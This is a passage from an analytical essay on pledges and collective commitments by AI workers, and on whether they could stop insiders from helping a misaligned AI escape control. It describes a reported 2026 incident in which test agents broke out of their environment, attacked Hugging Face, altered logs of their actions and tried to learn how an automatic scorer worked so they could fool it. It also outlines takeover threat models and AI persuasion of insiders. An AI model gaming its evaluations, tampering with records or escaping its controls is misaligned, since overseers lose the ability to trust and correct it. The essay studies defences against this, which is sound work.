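A rebel in Kenya or revolutionary France might have had to keep an oath for years at the risk of death, while participants in these experiments swore shortly before playing for modest sums. Nobody knows with much confidence whether the effects would grow or shrink under greater pressure. Someone who will not lie for €5 might lie to save a child. But the participants were mostly strangers with no shared cause, and an oath among friends who believe in what they are doing could well be stronger.

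Most promises probably weaken over time, as people forget how they felt when they swore and changing circumstances give them excuses. A coalition could ask members to renew their oaths, but each renewal gives them a chance to refuse, and everyone would notice if many did.

The most important omission is an opponent who can respond. In the example of the underground cell with a forfeit of 8, a member got 10 by staying loyal and 7 by informing on a loyal colleague. The police can change his mind by adding a little more than 3. If the cell raises the forfeit to 12, the police can raise their offer by 4. They can wait to see the forfeit before making an offer, and they may need only one informer.

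Researchers could test this cheaply in a laboratory by paying a third player whenever a pair fails to cooperate. That player could offer part of the money to whichever of the two betrays the other first. Some pairs, chosen at random, would swear an oath or post a forfeit beforehand. The extra money needed to bribe someone who had sworn, compared with someone who had not, would be a fair estimate of how strongly the oath bound them.

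## Pledges by people who build AI, 2018–2026

Since 2018, researchers and engineers at AI companies have made collective promises and threats with much more at stake than in the experiments, where volunteers swore to strangers over small sums. They were usually resisting an employer or a government rather than an AI system, but they are among the people whose help would be most useful to a misaligned AI.

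### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. About 500 employees signed a letter of protest at first, and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of that day.

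The signers wanted the board to reinstate Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, appoint new independent directors, and resign. If it didn't, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and follow the two men to Microsoft (letter reproduced in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*).

The threat was easy to believe because the signers had little to lose by carrying it out. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for every OpenAI employee (quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*). If they had left, the directors would have had almost nothing to run. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted a prediction that without the people behind its products, OpenAI would be "a shell of what it once was". Within days Altman was chief executive again, though one of the directors who had dismissed him kept his seat.

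Members who have somewhere else to go are a risk to a rebel army, but having another job to go to gave OpenAI's employees their leverage, because they were threatening to leave rather than promising to stay.

Still, the letter bound nobody, because it said only that signers "may" resign, and they could stay without breaking a promise. The board gave way, so nobody learned how many would have left. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though he had helped to remove Altman. By Monday evening only 23 people had not signed, so not signing had become conspicuous. Some of the last signers may have been no more committed than the English parishioners who took the covenant of 1644 in front of their neighbours.

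The directors' job included restraining the company if they thought it was acting against the public interest. The staff showed they could defeat that restraint by acting together, whether or not the board had used it wisely. Solidarity among people who build AI can therefore weaken oversight as well as strengthen it.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026 the Pentagon was negotiating with the AI company Anthropic over how the armed forces could use its model, Claude. Anthropic was already a willing military supplier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted permission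 to use the model for "all lawful purposes".

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to drop its objections to two uses of its technology. Officials said that if it refused, they might both force it to hand over the technology and bar it from future defence work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in either use and called the request simple common sense.

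That week, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same demands (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and wrote that this could work only if "none of us know where the others stand". They said the letter was meant to create "shared understanding and solidarity" (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026).

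The organisers checked that each signer worked at one of the companies, but let signers hide their names from the public. By Thursday evening more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. They made up under 0.1 per cent of the nearly 200,000 employees at Google's parent company and perhaps 0.5 per cent of the fewer than 10,000 at OpenAI. Most of Google's staff do not build AI models, so the share was higher among those who do. The total number of signers rose to nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put it at nearly a thousand.

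Verified but anonymous signatures gave everyone a count they could trust and protected signers from their employers, but nobody could hold an anonymous signer to the pledge. The American delegates of 1776 could see one another's signatures, even though they hid them from the king for six months.

### Whether knowing was enough

The signers relied on common knowledge to keep the companies united. Whether this could work depended on what each company could gain by signing alone.

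Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each get a payoff of 6 if both refuse the Pentagon and 2 if both accept, and a company that refuses while its rival accepts gets 0. If accepting alone yields 4, perhaps because staff and customers would be angry, each company does best to refuse as long as it expects the other to refuse. A letter that revealed everyone's resolve could then keep both companies refusing. But if accepting alone yields 9, because the company takes over its rival's business, each will accept even if it is certain the other will refuse.

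What happened looks more like the second case. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon only hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI knew Anthropic's exact position and had publicly said it supported the same limits.

The employees could have changed this calculation by giving their leaders more to lose if they accepted. OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign in 2023, but the 2026 signers made a request without a threat, so their leaders had to guess how many of them would leave. The signers were also not the people negotiating the contracts.

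### What followed

Anthropic refused, and the administration cancelled its government contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a label it had previously applied only to foreign companies. Anthropic sued. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, filed a court brief supporting their competitor, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. They were acting in a personal capacity, but signing a court document against the government by name takes more nerve than signing a letter anonymously.

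In August a judge in California found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A government buyer can therefore see a supplier's firm commitment as a risk of sabotage.

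OpenAI's deal provoked staff dissent and a customer boycott. Altman apologised for having been "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of the contract, so protest had some effect after the deal was made. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". It is less clear what the final terms allow. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Demanded OpenAI Build AI That 'Rarely Says No' to Military Orders* (2026) describes a released Pentagon document that sought models with minimal refusal rates, but OpenAI and officials dispute whether that wording reached the contract.

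Google signed its deal with the Pentagon in late April. Nearly 600 employees had signed an open letter opposing the deal when news of it leaked, and about a thousand eventually signed the letter. The contract allows "any lawful" government purpose, but says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that this wording imposes no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock, also thought the contract obliged Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses the government wants. He thought OpenAI's terms were somewhat stricter, at least in the part OpenAI had published.

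By 1 May the government could name eight companies with agreements to put AI on its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). A coalition of suppliers fails unless nearly all of them refuse, because the buyer needs only one good supplier to accept. The underground cell in the earlier example had the same weakness, since the police needed only one informer. Each company that signed also made refusing seem more pointless to the next.

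### Who left, and what leverage they had

None of the letter's signers had promised to resign, but some Google employees did resign. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, quit after the company signed it. By August, several employees had said publicly that they resigned over the contract (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

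Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, left in October. So did Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, she urged her colleagues to "stay human".

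*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of interviews by the BBC, adds that Liguori believed she was forbidden to criticise Google for the rest of her life and said colleagues feared retaliation. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. If she was right about her contract, it worked as a commitment device in the company's favour. She could still leave, but the contract discouraged people who left from telling others why, and hearing those reasons might lead others to resign too.

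These people gave up good jobs without having promised to. But they left one or two at a time over about six months, so Google could replace each one before the next left. The company also lost some of its strongest objectors. If 50 people had pledged in March to leave on the day Google signed, its leaders would have had to weigh losing all 50 before deciding.

Google's workers had won a similar fight in 2018. Thousands of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

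Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that workers had less influence by 2026, partly because layoffs had made them easier to replace and managers hoped AI might do some of their work. She said Google had also closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists after the Maven protests. One DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the new contract or the letter opposing it.

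The closed mailing lists may have mattered as much as the layoffs. An employee who can't see how many colleagues object has little reason to think a protest would succeed, even if most of them object. "We Will Not Be Divided" was partly a way around this, because it counted objectors on a website the companies did not control.

### The pledge against autonomous weapons

Some of the people involved had made a much more definite promise eight years earlier. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of new technology, published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counts more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals as signers. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed as an individual,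 as did Dean and Elon Musk.

Signers called on governments to legislate and, in the meantime, bound themselves. "We opt to hold ourselves to a high standard," they declared, as quoted in Fortune (2018). They pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons. The accompanying announcement defined them as weapons that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. It excluded drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons.

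In 2026 Google and Musk's company xAI agreed to supply their AI for any lawful military purpose. The signers could argue that this did not break their pledge, because a general-purpose model is not a weapon and today's models are too slow and too large to run on a drone, as the anonymous DeepMind researcher also pointed out. Critics could reply that a company supports autonomous weapons if it supplies a military that may use its model in them and gives up any power to forbid that use. The word "support" is broad, which makes the pledge sound demanding, but it is also vague enough that a signer can stay in his job without clearly breaking his word.

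A clear breach would be hard to detect in any case. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI and to have no right to control or veto those uses. Anyone could see a French deputy break his oath by walking out in 1789, but nobody outside a classified network can see whether a model is helping to choose targets. The pledge also set no penalty, so a signer risked at most criticism.

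Dean's case shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell whether someone quit to keep a pledge. He left Google in August 2026, a little over three months after it signed the contract, but he left to found a company with three colleagues. According to Fortune (2026), Google's parent company is a founding investor and will supply the new company's computing power. He may have left to keep his pledge, to pursue a good opportunity, or both.

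### Promises that a company can rewrite

Companies have also made promises, and DeepMind's staff had several to rely on. Hassabis has said that when the founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, the terms ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology, as Turner recalls in an article for Transformer, a publication about AI. In 2018, after the Maven protests, Google adopted AI principles and promised not to design or deploy AI in weapons whose main purpose is to injure people.

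In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. In February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles, so the classified contract it signed fourteen months later broke no company rule.

Schelling's house buyer was bound because someone else would collect his $5,000 if he broke his commitment. Google had given no one a similar stake, and it could change its principles without anyone's consent. Publishing the principles did help employees see when Google removed the promise, though most of them stayed. A careful worker might have treated the deletion as the moment to act, since the company was then free again to sign contracts the promise had ruled out.

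Anthropic also kept the power to rewrite some of its promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, described which safeguards it would have in place as its models became more capable, and it has revised the policy several times since. A developer may have good reasons to revise such a policy as it learns more, but it is also likely to learn most about what a promise requires just when it wants to drop it. Anthropic did keep its two limits on military use, and lost its government contracts as a result. The dispute over those limits was current and involved a named customer and a deadline, so everyone could see whether Anthropic had given way.

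### Oaths for a profession without licences

Another approach is to bind individual engineers, much as doctors swear to put patients first. The Oxford Oath for AI is one attempt at this, and others have proposed licensing AI engineers.

An oath alone would probably have a modest effect, as the honesty oaths in the tax experiment did. A doctor who betrays patients also risks losing the right to practise anywhere in the country, but AI engineers need no licence to train a model, so an engineer who broke such an oath could immediately take the same skills to another company.

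A licence would add a penalty for breaking the oath, and it could also protect people who keep it. An engineer told to do something forbidden could say that obeying would end her career. Her employer could not simply give the task to a colleague, because every licensed colleague would face the same rule.

However, licences usually depend on the state. In 2026 the US government wanted fewer restrictions and was willing to punish a company that insisted on them. Such a government could rewrite the licensing rules or exempt military work from them. A licence might therefore be fairly good at restraining an engineer whose employer wanted to break the law, but it would do little to protect one whose government wanted something her oath forbade.

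### Pledges and petitions

The signers of a pledge say what they will do themselves, so each of them can later break it. The signers of a petition ask someone else to act, and a signer has kept faith with it as soon as the ink is dry. News reports often use the same words for both, and a long list of names looks equally impressive on either. The best-known statements by AI workers asked a good deal more of other people than of the signers:

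| Statement | What the signers undertook | Whom they asked to act |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | To take no part in such weapons and give them no support | Governments and other companies |
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | Possibly to resign | OpenAI's board |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Nothing | The leaders of Google and OpenAI |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Nothing | The US government |

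More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026), they wanted the government to support an international effort to build tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary. They did not offer to slow down themselves, and one policy specialist who had talked to many of them said they did not want a pause.

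Asking the government first is reasonable, because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, and an outside body could check that everyone followed the same rules. The Athenian amnesty of 403 BC had a similar advantage because Sparta backed it. A petition can also create common knowledge. After July, a worried researcher at any of these companies knew that hundreds of colleagues and rivals were willing to say publicly that the world might need to slow down. But the statement doesn't help predict what any of them would do if the government did nothing. The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the Team Human statement also ask others to act.

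"Pacing the Frontier" is also the statement that comes closest to addressing the danger of a misaligned AI. Its signers worried about systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They published it days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Biddle mentions a wave of researchers who quit for fear that AI might turn against humanity, but they seem to have decided separately. No prominent pledge by AI workers appears to commit its signers to refuse to help an AI system, or someone acting for it, take power.

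## Whether such commitments could stop people from aiding a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI trying to get more freedom than its developers allowed would probably need help from people, at least at first. It might need someone to approve its access to a computer, copy its files somewhere the developers could not reach, or keep quiet about what it had done. The people best placed to do these things could pledge in advance to refuse. How well such a pledge would work depends on why they might be tempted to help, and on how an AI differs from the kings and colonial governments that earlier coalitions faced.

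### Why anyone would help

The simplest motive is money, and AI agents can already hire people. On the website RentAHuman, agents search for people by skill, location and price, then post tasks and pay for them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July 2026, by the site's own count. Semafor mentions advertisements offering $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington, and an agent that paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low at a convention it was helping to run.

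An AI with money can evidently hire people to do physical work, even without a body or human allies. Delivering beer does not help an AI take power, and a company or developer has usually set the agent its task. But Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that agents could soon organise crimes this way, and that the people they hire might not know they were taking part in one. Those people's criminal liability would probably depend on what they knew. Similarly, a pledge cannot stop people from helping a misaligned AI if they don't realise they are doing so.

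Fear is a second motive. Someone who expects an AI to win might help it early in the hope of being spared, as a rebel might submit before the king's army arrives. This still seems hypothetical, because few people yet think an AI is about to defeat them.

Others might help because they think it is right. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note that its publisher calls rough, Davidson (2025) suggests that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Davidson regards AI takeover as a serious risk and was not urging anyone to assist one. But a reader who accepted the argument and thought some group of people was about to seize power could come to see helping an AI as the lesser evil.

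Some people have already tried to rescue an AI they believed was conscious. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a man, identified only as James, who became convinced that ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI. He kept this secret because he feared OpenAI would shut ChatGPT down. According to a lawsuit described by Fortune (2026), a Florida man named Jonathan Gavalas believed that Google's Gemini was his wife and was trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. He went there armed with knives and killed himself a few days later. Neither man worked for an AI company or could have freed an AI. But they weren't acting for money, and a fine would probably have done little to deter them.

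Insiders may be harder to mislead, but they will also face better arguments. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that AI systems have been more persuasive than paid human experts. It also reports that in July 2026 an AI agent tried and failed to talk a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

### An opponent that can forgive anything

Nobody has tried collective oaths or bridge-burning commitments against a misaligned AI, so any judgement about whether they would work has to be inferred from the historical cases.

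Burning bridges depends on an opponent who holds grudges. Charles II wanted to punish the men who had killed his father, and Louis XVIII's supporters demanded revenge even after he had promised not to take it. An AI that mainly wanted computing power would have no such personal grievance and might have no supporters to satisfy. It could still benefit from recruiting an engineer who had publicly called for its deletion if she had a password it needed. It might threaten to punish its critics to frighten others, but it could privately exempt anyone useful.

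A member's conscience is a more reliable restraint, because guilt can deter someone from taking even a secret payment. But someone whom the AI has convinced of its good intentions will not feel guilty about helping it. In the honesty experiments, an oath worked best when the instructions explicitly called false statements lies. A promise never to help "a misaligned AI" leaves each signer to decide which systems are misaligned, much as Athenians had to decide for themselves who was a tyrant. Signers would have much less to decide if they promised never to copy an AI's files without permission.

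A fine or forfeit works only if someone discovers that a signer helped the AI. Knowing that colleagues have also pledged should reassure people who would otherwise expect them to defect quickly. But an AI that can write convincing messages could tell each signer separately that the others have already given in. Signers should therefore meet in person from time to time, since such meetings are hard to fake, though slow.

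### What its promises would be worth

An AI's promise to reward people after it has won is valuable only if the AI then chooses to keep it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) applies a standard idea from the study of war, that a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. In the paper's basic model, an AI that does not care about people and cannot be hurt by them will give them at most the share of its output that depends on their cooperation. If it would lose 5 per cent of its output without them, it gives them at most 5 per cent of its resources, and if it would lose nothing, it gives them nothing.

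Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives another reason to distrust an AI's promises. Human enemies limit their wars partly by matching each other's restraint, for example over prisoners, cities and borders. An AI may have no cities or civilians of its own, so there would be no obvious rule each side could expect the other to respect. A defector would be relying on a promise backed by neither custom nor a court.

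People who help a human dictator could face a similar danger. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that someone who seized power with AI could later replace even their closest allies with loyal machines. Past rulers needed soldiers and officials, so they had to keep some supporters content. A ruler that no longer needs supporters, whether human or AI, has less reason to keep its promises to them.

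In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) is more hopeful about how a selfish AI would behave, arguing that even a very powerful one might trade with people instead of robbing them. It would do so if they could still punish theft or move to a rival AI that treated them better. If they were trapped, a patient AI would still leave them part of what they produced, because ruined people produce less. If they threatened to produce only enough to live on, it might have to pay them in advance. The worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor leave.

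These are reasons for an AI to spare people in general, and they give it little reason to favour those who helped it. An engineer who has already handed over a password has nothing left to bargain with. If Thompson is right that a victorious AI would keep productive people alive, it would also spare productive people who had refused to help it. Thompson does not discuss defectors, so this is an inference. The argument therefore weakens the case for helping an AI out of fear.

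There are better reasons to trust an AI's promise. Keeping a few hundred helpers comfortable might take almost none of its resources. It might still face rival AIs whose future cooperation depended on its reputation. It might also be only partly misaligned and care somewhat about keeping its word. And it could pay in advance, so the helper wouldn't need to trust it, though the helper could then take the money and report the offer.

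A selfish person does not need much confidence in the AI's promise to have a reason to help it, because the alternative may be so bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insider values her present life at 0 and her fate under a hostile AI at −100. The AI promises its helpers a life as good as the one they have now. It has a 30 per cent chance of winning without her help and a 31 per cent chance with it.

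If she refuses, her expected payoff is −30. If she helps and thinks there is a one in ten chance that the promise is honest, her expected payoff is 0.31 × 0.9 × −100, or −27.9, so helping looks slightly better. An expected penalty of just over 3 if humans win would make refusing the better choice. If she thought the promise had an even chance of being honest, the penalty would have to be about 21.

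The result also depends on how much her help matters. Suppose it would raise the AI's chance of winning from 30 to 35 per cent, and she thinks the promise has a one-in-ten chance of being kept. Helping is then worth −31.5, and refusing is better for her even if nobody would punish her for helping. The people with the most useful access may therefore have the strongest selfish reason to refuse, provided they understand how useful it is. Someone who thinks the AI will win anyway has much less reason to refuse. Telling insiders how much damage each of them could do might strengthen a pledge more than solemn wording would.

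### One helper or twenty

A pledge that changes many people's minds can still fail if the AI needs only one helper. Suppose that 200 people at a company have the access it needs, and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of agreeing to help. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. If a pledge halves each person's chance to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one helper is still about 87 per cent. Getting it below 10 per cent would require cutting each person's chance to about one in 1,900.

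A pledge can achieve much more if the AI needs many helpers. Suppose each of the 200 has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, and a pledge cuts that to 5 per cent:

| Helpers the AI needs | Chance of finding them without the pledge | Chance with the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53% | under 1% |
| 10 | over 99% | 55% |
| 5 | over 99% | 97% |
| 1 | over 99% | over 99% |

These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the table shows why automation weakens pledges. As AI systems do more of the work of running a laboratory, an AI that once needed twenty people might need five, and the same pledge would go from nearly decisive to nearly useless. Forethought similarly argues that automation removes the need for coup plotters to win over soldiers and officials who might refuse.

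A company can use access rules to raise the number of people a misaligned AI would need to help it. Suppose a pledge lowered each person's chance of helping from 2 to 1 per cent. If the most dangerous steps required five people to act together, the pledge would lower the AI's chance of finding enough helpers from 37 to 5 per cent. If they required only one person, it would lower that chance from 98 to 87 per cent. So a laboratory that wants its staff's promises to be effective should first make sure that no single person can do much harm.

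These figures assume that people decide independently. They might not, especially if the AI uses one very good argument on everyone. If people think alike, the AI is more likely to recruit a large group but less likely to recruit anyone at all. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it has an argument that would win over half the staff, and that otherwise nobody agrees. Each person's chance of helping is still 5 per cent. But the AI's chance of getting 20 helpers rises from under 1 per cent to about 10 per cent, while its chance of getting at least one falls from near certainty to about 10 per cent.

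### A draft pledge

Existing pledges by AI workers mostly concern weapons or ask someone else to act. The following draft is original, and no organisation has adopted or tested it:

> Until 31 December 2028, I will not knowingly help an AI system, or anyone using one, to escape the controls that the law and its developer's present rules require. I will not give it copies of itself, passwords, money or computing power that those rules forbid, and I will not hide or falsify evidence of what it has done. I will keep this promise even if my employer tells me to break it or I come to believe that the system is harmless or deserves to be free. If anyone asks me to do these things, I will tell the pledge's panel within two days. If I have already done them, I will tell the panel that too.

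The forbidden acts are deliberately narrow. A signer may still argue publicly that AI systems deserve rights, that a particular model is safe, or that the rules are foolish, but she agrees not to act on such views alone and in secret. James had to hide his plan to free ChatGPT from the people who could have stopped it. A duty to talk to another human first might help someone in his position more than any penalty.

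If an AI did deserve to be free, people who kept this pledge would delay its release while they argued through lawful channels. That delay would be a real drawback, but it seems acceptable because freeing an AI wrongly might be impossible to undo.

Companies can rewrite their promises, but the words "present rules" would keep signers bound to a rule even if a manager deleted it from the company's website. A developer may still have good reasons to loosen a rule, so the panel would need the power to accept changes.

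The panel should consist of people who do not work for an AI company or depend on one for money. It would verify signatures, receive confessions and decide disputes. It would have to do its most sensitive work in person and on paper, since an AI that could read its files would learn whom to avoid.

The first people to sign should be those with dangerous access, such as the engineers who can copy a model's files, change its training or switch off its monitoring. Their signatures would do more than ten thousand from the public, though the public ones would attract more attention. The share of insiders who sign also matters. If only 150 of the 200 insiders in the earlier example signed, and each signer's chance of helping fell from 2 to 1 per cent, the AI would still have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one helper. Those who volunteered would probably be the people who needed the pledge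 least. The same problem makes the American signers' loyalty hard to interpret.

With an end date, signers don't have to guess whether an old promise still applies after circumstances change. During the English dispute over the Engagement, people argued that almost any change could release them from an oath. But if every promise expired on the same day, the AI could wait until then. Signers could avoid this by renewing at different times, perhaps with a few of them renewing each month. The law would still apply to anyone who let the promise lapse.

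### Testing the trigger at Hugging Face

The ban on secret help is always in force, so it needs no trigger clause. Signers might also agree to make a sacrifice in an emergency, such as stopping all work that gives a particular system more access, but then they need to know when the emergency has begun. A case from the summer of 2026 shows how hard that is to tell.

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, some of the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 1,200 agents had been using an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

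Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that well before that, in late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

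Forlini gives the later dates. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between the 11th and the 13th. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

Three possible triggers would have worked very differently:

| Possible trigger | When it would have applied | Main difficulty |
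|---|---|---|
| An AI system is trying to take power from humans | Probably never | The agents seem to have wanted to pass a test |
| An AI system has exceeded the limits its developer set | Late May | This happens too often to count as an emergency |
| An AI system has broken into outside computers, and an independent panel has confirmed it | 20 July at the earliest | The attack had peaked a week before |

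The first trigger fails because it depends on motive. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had gone to extreme lengths "to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and had been looking for the test's solutions. But five weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that the agents could already produce answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Experts with access to the agents' written reasoning needed weeks to establish their motive, so an engineer on a night shift could not be expected to know it.

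A trigger based on an AI exceeding its limits would have applied in time, but also constantly. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that every major laboratory had identified the same challenge. Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during tests. Signers who had to stop work each time would soon start ignoring the trigger.

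A break-in is a much better trigger because investigators can check whether it happened. The panel would still have to find out about it. The agents also tampered with records of their own actions, so a panel that relied on a company's logs might see only what the agents had left there. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. That would give the panel the facts it needed, though it would still be slow.

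One solution is to have a quick trigger for a temporary pause and a slower one for a permanent commitment. If two signers from different teams each reported that an AI system had got past its controls and might still be spreading, every signer would stop extending that system's access for three days. The pause would then end unless the panel confirmed the danger. In May and June, people at OpenAI had each seen different pieces of what was happening, and a rule like this might have led them to compare notes. It might also have produced several false alarms, but a mistaken three-day pause in extending one system's access would do fairly little harm.

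Nobody has reported that an OpenAI employee knowingly helped the agents, so the pledge's central promise would have changed nothing in July. The case also shows why the pledge must not penalize people who help unknowingly. The staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June made a mistake, and if they had feared losing their savings over it, the next team to notice something odd might have kept quiet.

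### What signers could lose

A coalition should not copy the revolutionaries who bound their members by having them commit a crime together, because crimes have victims. The method doesn't gain much loyalty either, since most of the recruits whom the Lord's Resistance Army forced to kill went home when they could.

Binding signers through a shared crime would also backfire, because their guilty secret would give the AI leverage over them. The regicides of 1649 were bound to their cause because a restored king would punish them. Engineers who sabotaged a rival's data centre would instead fear human police and courts, and the AI would be the only party able to offer them an escape. It could threaten to expose them or promise to destroy the evidence.

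Lawful stakes, such as company shares, are safer. Many AI workers receive part of their pay in shares that they cannot sell for years. A signer could place some of these with an independent trustee, who would return them when the pledge ended unless the panel found that she had broken it. Half of any forfeited shares could go to the people she had harmed, since cautious people are more willing to cooperate when the stake would compensate them for a betrayal. Lawyers would have to check whether courts would enforce such an agreement, and the answer may differ by country.

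The stake would deter a signer from accepting small offers but not large ones. Suppose she has deposited $500,000 and thinks she has a one-in-five chance of being caught if she helps an AI. Her expected loss is $100,000, so an AI could tempt her with $150,000. If the deposit were doubled, the AI would have to offer more than $200,000. Larger payments are harder to hide, so a larger deposit may help investigators even when it fails to deter the signer.

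The panel would need strong evidence before it took anyone's money. A misaligned AI that can alter logs could frame a loyal engineer, or threaten to frame her unless she cooperated. At a minimum, the panel should not rely solely on computer records that the AI could have changed, and it should let the accused see the evidence and respond to it.

Criminal law could give people more to lose. Krook proposes making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards, and holding people liable without proof of intent where the risks are common knowledge. A pledge might make such laws easier to apply, because someone who had signed a list of forbidden acts would struggle to claim they hadn't understood what those acts were. But Krook writes about crimes in general. Legislators would also have to decide how far to punish someone who honestly thought an AI was harmless.

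### A way back for those who confess

An insider's first favour to an AI might be small, such as ignoring an odd entry in a log. The AI could then threaten to reveal the favour unless she did something worse. She would be less vulnerable to this threat if she could confess without serious consequences.

The panel could therefore return the whole stake to anyone who reported a breach within two days, and part of it to anyone who came forward later but before investigators knew. Anyone who came forward after that would get nothing back. The panel could also promise to tell the person's employer only what the employer needed to know to repair the damage. It could not promise immunity from prosecution, which only the authorities can grant, so it would have to agree on a procedure with them beforehand.

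Cleansing ceremonies let families in Kenya and Uganda take people back without pretending nothing had happened. Engineers would probably not want a ceremony, but they would need assurance that colleagues would work with them again. A short written finding that the matter was closed might be enough.

A way back could also make it riskier for the AI to offer people money. If the panel paid a reward to anyone who reported an approach, the AI could not tell whether someone who took its money meant to help it or to report it for the reward. Some people would invent reports to get the reward, so the panel should pay only for approaches it could confirm.

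### A list of targets

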